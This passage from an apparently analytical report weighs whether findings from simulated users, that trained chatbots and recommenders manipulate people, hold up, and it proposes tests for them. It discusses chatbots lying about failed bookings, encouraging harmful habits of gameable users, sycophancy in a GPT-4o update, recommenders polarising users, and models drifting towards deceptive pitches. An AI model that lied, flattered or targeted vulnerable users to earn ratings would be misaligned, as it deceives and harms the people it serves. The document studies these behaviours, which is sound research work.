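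Some real people behave in ways that look implausible, but that doesn't justify accepting every simulated response. A team could defend almost any absurd response by saying that somebody might react that way. A simulator full of such people would make every policy look manipulative, so a company couldn't use the results to decide which one to fix.

The team can also record a finding as unresolved, rather than accepting or rejecting it, and say what evidence would settle it. A lenient limit makes sense for deciding whether to investigate a policy further, because the next test usually takes few resources, but a claim about how many people a policy would manipulate needs stronger evidence.

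### Comparing simulated users with similar people

Much of the conflict between the two errors comes from comparing every simulated user with the general population. A team can instead describe the type of person it is simulating and ask how such people behave. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that delusional thinking arises when a user's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with traits of the chatbot, such as flattery. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) similarly propose that dependence on a chatbot can interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Neither paper establishes the mechanism, but Sharma and colleagues' data fit the general idea. Signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs were more common in conversations where users were vulnerable, strongly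 attached to Claude or dependent on it.

Judging by type also makes rare behaviour much easier to study. Suppose 0.5% of users have a history of mania and have recently stopped sleeping, and everyone who shows signs of psychosis or mania belongs to this group. A behaviour with a rate of 0.07% among all users then has a rate of 14% within the group. Ruling out a rate of 14% takes about 20 people from the group, while ruling out 0.07% takes about 4,300 from the general population. It would be wrong to test a manipulative chatbot on those 20 people, but researchers can use clinical records and donated chat logs to see how similar people have responded to ordinary chatbots.

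The description of a person must not include the response it is meant to explain. For example, "a person who believes whatever a chatbot says" makes any change of belief plausible. The team should instead use descriptions it can check against real cases, such as "a person with a history of mania who has slept two hours a night this week". It should write them before it sees which simulated users the policy affected, or it will be tempted to invent a type of person for every odd result.

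### The path as well as the end point

A simulated user who believes that a chatbot has chosen her for a secret mission resembles several real people. Whether she is plausible depends largely on how she came to believe it.

Suppose one simulated user adopts the belief after a single message and keeps chatting for 20 minutes a day. Another adopts it after 11 weeks and 240 conversations. Her daily use rises from 20 minutes to six hours, she asks several times whether she is imagining things, and the chatbot reassures her each time. She tells her family less and sleeps less. Both users end with the same score on a belief scale, but only the second has a history like those in the human records. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most groups of conversations with serious potential to distort beliefs escalated, as users asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it.

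Whether a simulated session is plausible also depends on what happens afterwards. The man who played for 50 hours ate and drank very little, then collapsed and died. A simulated player who plays the same way for 50 hours and starts again at full speed the next morning matches the length of a real session but shows none of its physical effects. A policy that earns reward from the renewed play is probably exploiting the simulator, even though the 50 hours were possible.

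To use this test, a team could remove the final part of each history from simulated users who reached an extreme, then ask clinicians or researchers who have read donated logs whether the rest resembles a real case. The readers should see real and simulated histories mixed and unlabelled. The team could also rerun the simulation without the chatbot's reassurance to see if the user still reaches the belief.

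Requiring a slow path would also create false rejections. Shah and Morrin's patient had only a week of escalating disturbance before he went to hospital. Moore and colleagues studied 19 logs, all in English and all shared by users or families who recognised the harm. A path that matches none of these logs deserves a closer look, but so few cases can't show all the ways people reach an extreme.

### Stating the share of users

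A finding that holds for a few people should come with an estimate of how many. Suppose a policy moves 60% of severely vulnerable simulated users at least 40 points towards a false belief, on a 100-point scale, and has no effect on anyone else. If such users make up 10% of the simulated population, the policy appears to manipulate 6% of users. If they make up 0.3% of real users, the estimate falls to 0.18%, which is still 180,000 people on a service with 100 million users. If each of those people shifted by 40 points, the average shift across all users would be only 0.07 points.

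The team therefore has to report the effect within each type of user separately from that type's share of real users, because the two numbers rest on different evidence. The 60% comes from the simulator, while the 0.3% has to come from data on people, and the available data often measure something other than the share of users. For example, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, but the share of users could be much larger or smaller.

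Each number also needs a range. If the effect on vulnerable users could plausibly be from 30% to 80%, and their share of the population from 0.1% to 0.5%, the policy might manipulate between 0.03% and 0.4% of users. A trial in which none of 1,000 randomly chosen people responded would exclude rates above 0.3%, which covers the top of that range but not the estimate of 0.18%.

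## Applying the tests to published findings of manipulation

Several well-known findings of manipulation come from policies trained entirely on simulated users. The tests lead to one of three verdicts on each finding. A finding is rejected if it depends on responses that people don't give. It is supported if it holds even for the least susceptible population that fits the human data, or if people have confirmed it directly. Otherwise it is conditional on a stated kind of user. The verdicts below are this report's judgements based on the published experiments, not the researchers' own conclusions.

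### Four chatbots trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users in four settings. In the therapy setting, users describe a harmful habit such as gambling. In the booking setting, they ask for a flight, table, room or ticket, and the booking tool returns an error. In the advice setting, they are unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking. In the political setting, they ask a question that reveals their views. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

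A rating model stands in for the user's opinion, reading the conversation and rating the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a reply with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 9 scores 7.8. They treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then train the chatbot on both groups and repeat. In multi-turn conversations, a separate model predicts what the user does, such as ending the conversation or going through with the harmful act.

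Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the chatbot had already been safety-trained. It also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. So the behaviour isn't a quirk of one chatbot, but neither result tests the simulated users.

Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for harmful acts to improve later feedback. They tested no real users, because repeatedly deploying such chatbots would be costly and possibly unethical. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would, and that a small minority of real people who reward harmful replies would be enough to produce it. They also cite a human study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led language models to mislead paid annotators on factual and coding questions.

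The reply about a small minority works better for some settings than for others, because each setting assumes something different about people.

### A booking the user cannot check

A policy earns reward for lying about a failed booking if users rate a claimed success above an admitted failure. This assumption is plausible because almost anyone who wants a ticket and cannot see the tool's error message will be happier to hear that they have one.

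The constant failures matter less than they seem to. If the tool failed in only 2% of conversations, users who heard the truth about a failure would still give some of the lowest ratings. If all of those conversations fell into the bottom sixteenth of ratings, they would make up 32% of the thumbs-down examples, and training would still teach the chatbot not to admit failures.

The timing of the rating matters more. A real traveller eventually finds out that there is no ticket, so the deciding probe is to let the simulated user look for a confirmation before rating the chatbot. If the rating drops sharply, the simulator is behaving like a person, and the lie earned a high rating only because the rating came early. If the rating stays high, the simulator has a fault like one that *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted, in which a simulated user politely approves work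 despite errors or missing requirements.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this probe. Their simulated shoppers asked a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. When a shopper bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

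When shoppers rated the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the average outcome fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When shoppers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating, satisfaction and outcomes improved together. In an online study with real people, training with simulated outcomes also improved participants' choices and satisfaction.

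The finding that chatbots learn to lie about bookings is therefore supported when users give ratings before they can check whether the booking was made. This support doesn't extend to a subtler tactic. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot largely stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. That tactic earns reward only if people like being discouraged from a trip they asked for, which is much less obvious. Researchers could settle this at little risk by having volunteers use a mock booking site.

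### Agreement and encouragement

In the political setting, the rating model's instructions say that the user prefers replies that match their ideology, so the preference for agreement is an assumption of the experiment. The experiment shows that a chatbot with safety training learns to satisfy that preference even when the user's views are extreme.

There is real evidence for a milder version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.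 It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Tests before the release had not stopped it. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This fits what Liang and colleagues found about early ratings.

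The users in the GPT-4o episode were real, so a simulator fault can't explain it. The episode makes it credible that people reward agreement, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that people's ratings keep rising as agreement becomes more extreme. Real partisans could test this by rating a series of replies that run from neutral to fervent. If their ratings peaked at polite agreement, the most extreme replies in the simulation would come from extrapolation error. Until someone runs that test, the political finding depends on the assumption that people with extreme views reward replies that fully endorse them.

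The therapy setting assumes more. The rating model's instructions say that a gameable user who overspends would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that other users want the chatbot to advise against it. Many real people who overspend probably want both, and the simulation leaves them out. The contrast between the two groups makes it easier for the chatbot to learn whom to encourage.

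Some real people appear to reward harmful replies, judging by the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. To settle the question for the therapy setting, researchers could search similar records for conversations in which people disclosed a compulsive habit, then compare how those people rated encouragement and advice against it. For now, the finding applies only to people who have such habits and depend heavily on a chatbot, and only if they do rate encouragement more highly.

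### Finding one user in fifty

In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits of gameable simulated users even when they were only 2% of all users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A test of the chatbot's average behaviour would probably miss this.

The way the researchers picked training examples may have contributed to the result. If every conversation with a gameable user landed in the top or bottom sixteenth, that 2% of users would supply up to 32% of the examples in that group. A company that trained on all its users' ratings equally would give gameable users much less weight. The result also depends on whether the chatbot can recognise these users. In the main version, a note attached to each conversation described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

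Williams and colleagues changed the clues to check whether the word "gullible" was responsible. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users had red possessions, such as a lucky armband, and the others had blue ones. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than in the original version. In another version, the opening messages were the same for both groups, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with other users.

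These versions used an equal mix of gameable and other users, which makes gameable users much easier to recognise. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much rating from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. In an equal mix, any clue that is more common among gameable users is enough. If only 2% of users are gameable, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A trait that 60% of gameable users and 3% of others share would raise the probability that a user is gameable only to 29%.

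In the simulation, favourite colour perfectly identified the gameable users, which no real trait is likely to do. However, a chatbot that remembers months of conversations can combine many weak clues. The deciding test is to train with 2% gameable users and clues that are only as reliable as those in real chat logs. The researchers also chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it, and it is well above published rates of extreme behaviour such as signs of psychosis. The targeting result therefore depends on both the users described above and the chatbot having clues good enough to find them.

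### Harmful acts that users enjoy

The advice setting depends on three assumptions: the chatbot's reply changes whether the user acts, the user then has a good experience, and that experience raises the user's rating of the chatbot's later replies. The simulation builds in the last two.

Suppose encouragement makes a user 30 percentage points more likely to act. If acting always raises the later rating by 2 points, encouragement raises the average rating by 0.6 points. If instead only one user in five enjoys the act and raises their rating by 2 points, while the rest lower theirs by 2 points, encouragement lowers the average rating by 0.36 points. The chatbot would then get higher ratings by advising against the act, unless it could identify the users who would enjoy it, which Williams and colleagues suggest might be possible.

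The measure of harm is also less reliable here. In the other settings, another language model judges the chatbot's replies, so the simulated user affects only whether harmful replies earn reward. In the advice setting, harm is the share of simulated users who go through with the act, so an error in the user model affects both the reward and the measured harm. The researchers calculate that share from a 1-to-5 rating of how likely the user is to act, which they convert to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If the code doesn't rescale the rating first, even the lowest rating gives a 73% chance of acting. Anyone reusing the simulator should check this before running a more elaborate probe.

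The deciding test is to retrain the chatbot after varying how simulated users feel following the act, based on records of people's first experiences of gambling or smoking. The finding should be rejected as a claim about users in general, because many people do not enjoy such acts or thank the chatbot for them. A narrower claim, such as one about people who enjoy their first bets, would be conditional.

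| Setting | What people must do for the harm to pay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Booking (lying) | Prefer a claimed success to an admitted failure they cannot see | Supported, for ratings given before users can check |
| Political | Reward full agreement with extreme views | Conditional on people with such views |
| Therapy | Reward encouragement of a harmful habit | Conditional on dependent people with such a habit |
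| Advice | Act, enjoy it and give the chatbot credit | Rejected for users in general |

### A recommender that shows people what they dislike

Recommender studies usually have to assume how users change, as well as how they rate items. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulator with left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources and five users, who differ in how likely they are to click on articles from each source. The policy recommends 30 articles and earns a point for each click. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, they become more likely to click on left-wing articles, and right-wing users who see left-wing articles become more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

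The policy learned to identify which side the user was on, then show articles from the other side to polarise the user, and spend the second half of the session on articles from the user's own side. It did not try to polarise the centrist, whom the rule doesn't affect.

The result depends heavily on how much each opposing article changes the user. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for the others. Showing only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing article multiplies the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1, showing seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones gets about 18. But showing the first right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks on average, and the 29 left-wing articles after it make up the loss only if it raises the chance of a left-wing click by more than about 2.6%. As the paper describes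 the rule, the average increase only has to be above zero.

Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chance of a click at 75%, because a user who clicked on everything seemed unrealistically extreme. They call the cap arbitrary, but it probably didn't produce the finding. In the example with a factor of 1.1, polarising users still earns more clicks (13.8 against 12) when the cap is lowered to 50%. The responses missing from the simulation are more worrying, since no simulated user gets annoyed and leaves after seven unwelcome articles, and polarisation never fades.

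The researchers also tested the policy on four users who were not used in training, and it used the same strategy. These users differed from the original five only in their starting preferences and followed the same polarisation rule, so the test shows that the strategy doesn't depend on the original profiles. To serve as a held-out simulator, the new users would have needed a different rule, such as one in which opposing articles have no effect or make people more moderate.

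A crude baseline, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to polarisation even though a safer policy did about as well. The baseline's result also suggests that a designer could forbid the polarising strategy without losing much reward. The finding holds only for committed partisans, and only if an opposing article raises their interest in their own side enough to make up for the lost clicks. An experiment that showed people a few opposing articles and measured their later clicks could settle whether it does.

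### Harm that the user model understated

Carroll and colleagues could check their learned user model directly because the "real" users it imitated were also artificial. They trained a recommender in the learned model and then tested it on the "real" users. They measured engagement, how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes, and how much they would have valued them with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. Low values on the last two measures suggest that the recommender changed users in ways they might not endorse.

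| Recommender trained for engagement alone | Learned model's estimate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.49 | 6.40 |
| Value by original tastes | −0.80 | −1.24 |
| Value by tastes after random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| Total | 7.17 | 3.36 |

For the manipulative recommender, the learned model estimated engagement almost exactly, but its estimated total was more than twice the actual total. For a recommender that the researchers had penalised for shifting tastes, the estimated total was 15.15 and the actual total was 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from the manipulative one.

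Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up because it gives the recommender an incentive to manipulate users, and that real settings may not share this feature. The simulated users choose less randomly when they have certain tastes, so the recommender gets more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. A useful test would be to make users equally predictable whatever their tastes, then retrain the recommender. If the shift disappeared, it would depend on the assumption that predictability varies with taste.

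Success with artificial users cannot show that people behave the same way. The learned model also had the correct rule for how those users choose between items, except in one test of its predictions. The manipulation finding depends on viewers' tastes drifting towards what is convenient, which makes the viewers easier to predict. The method for detecting such shifts is promising even if few viewers are like that.

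### Simulated shoppers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over audiences of 20 simulated people. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements or social media posts, and learned from the versions that most of the audience preferred. Training made the models more successful in nearly every case, but in most cases it also made them produce misleading or inflammatory text more often.

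The researchers checked one result with people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's rate of 55.9%. This supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive.

The human test is much weaker evidence about deception. For this model, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The paper's summary gives this as a 14% increase, but it is only about three more pitches in 1,024. The researchers' check detected no misrepresentation in more than 97% of the trained model's pitches, so people may have preferred them for other reasons. A better test would show people pairs of pitches that differ only in one false claim.

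El and Zou also repeated the training with a second simulated audience, which they described by demographic traits (age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town) instead of biographies. The table shows the average change in how often each problem appeared.

| Problem | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
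| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

The increase in populism has the strongest support, because it appeared with both audiences and for every combination of model and training method. But GPT-4o-mini played both audiences, so both may have favored populist language that voters would not. The finding applies to voters only if they respond as these audiences did, and researchers could test this by asking people to choose between pairs of statements. The evidence on election disinformation and unsafe encouragement is weaker, because their average increases vanished when only the description of the audience changed. The increases might still occur with people, but it would be premature to claim that competing for approval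 increases either behavior in general.

Some newer work needs different tests because its simulated users approve of everything, so a model cannot gain approval by manipulating them. In one experiment, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) continuously updated a model on feedback from simulated users who gave only positive comments and accepted refusals without objection. Real people would not stay that uncritical for long, but any harmful change in the model would need an explanation other than manipulation for approval, and making the users harder to please would not test that explanation.

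### From a finding to a verdict

A team can apply the same reasoning to a new finding in five steps.

1. **State the claim.** Write down what the policy does, whom it harms and how the experiment measures the harm. Judge separate tactics separately, as with lying about a booking and discouraging one.
2. **Find what paid.** Read the policy's own conversations or recommendations and identify the simulated responses that earned the reward. List what each one assumes about people, including any assumption in a prompt or formula.
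3. **Replace the doubtful responses.** Change them to match the human data, retrain the policy and see whether it still manipulates. If it stops, and the data show that the people in the claim do not respond as the simulator did, the verdict is *rejected*.
4. **Look for the people who would respond.** If the finding depends on a particular kind of person, the verdict is *conditional*. Describe these people by something other than the response itself, such as a compulsive habit, and state what response the data would have to show. Report the harm within the group and a range for its share of users.
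5. **Try to make the finding fail.** Test the policy on the least susceptible population that fits the human data and on held-out simulators, and test a harmless version on volunteers if possible. If the effect survives, and the human data cover the tactic that produced it, the verdict is *supported*.

Agreement between simulators is not enough for the last verdict, because even simulators from different model families may share biases, as *MIMESIS* notes.

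If there are no human data on the response that earned the reward, a team should give a conditional verdict and name the missing measurement. Rejecting the finding would treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nobody responds that way. Calling it supported would let a simulator's designer prove a claim by writing it into the prompt. The team should also reopen a rejected finding if a new product reaches different people, or if later records show real users giving the response the team had ruled out.
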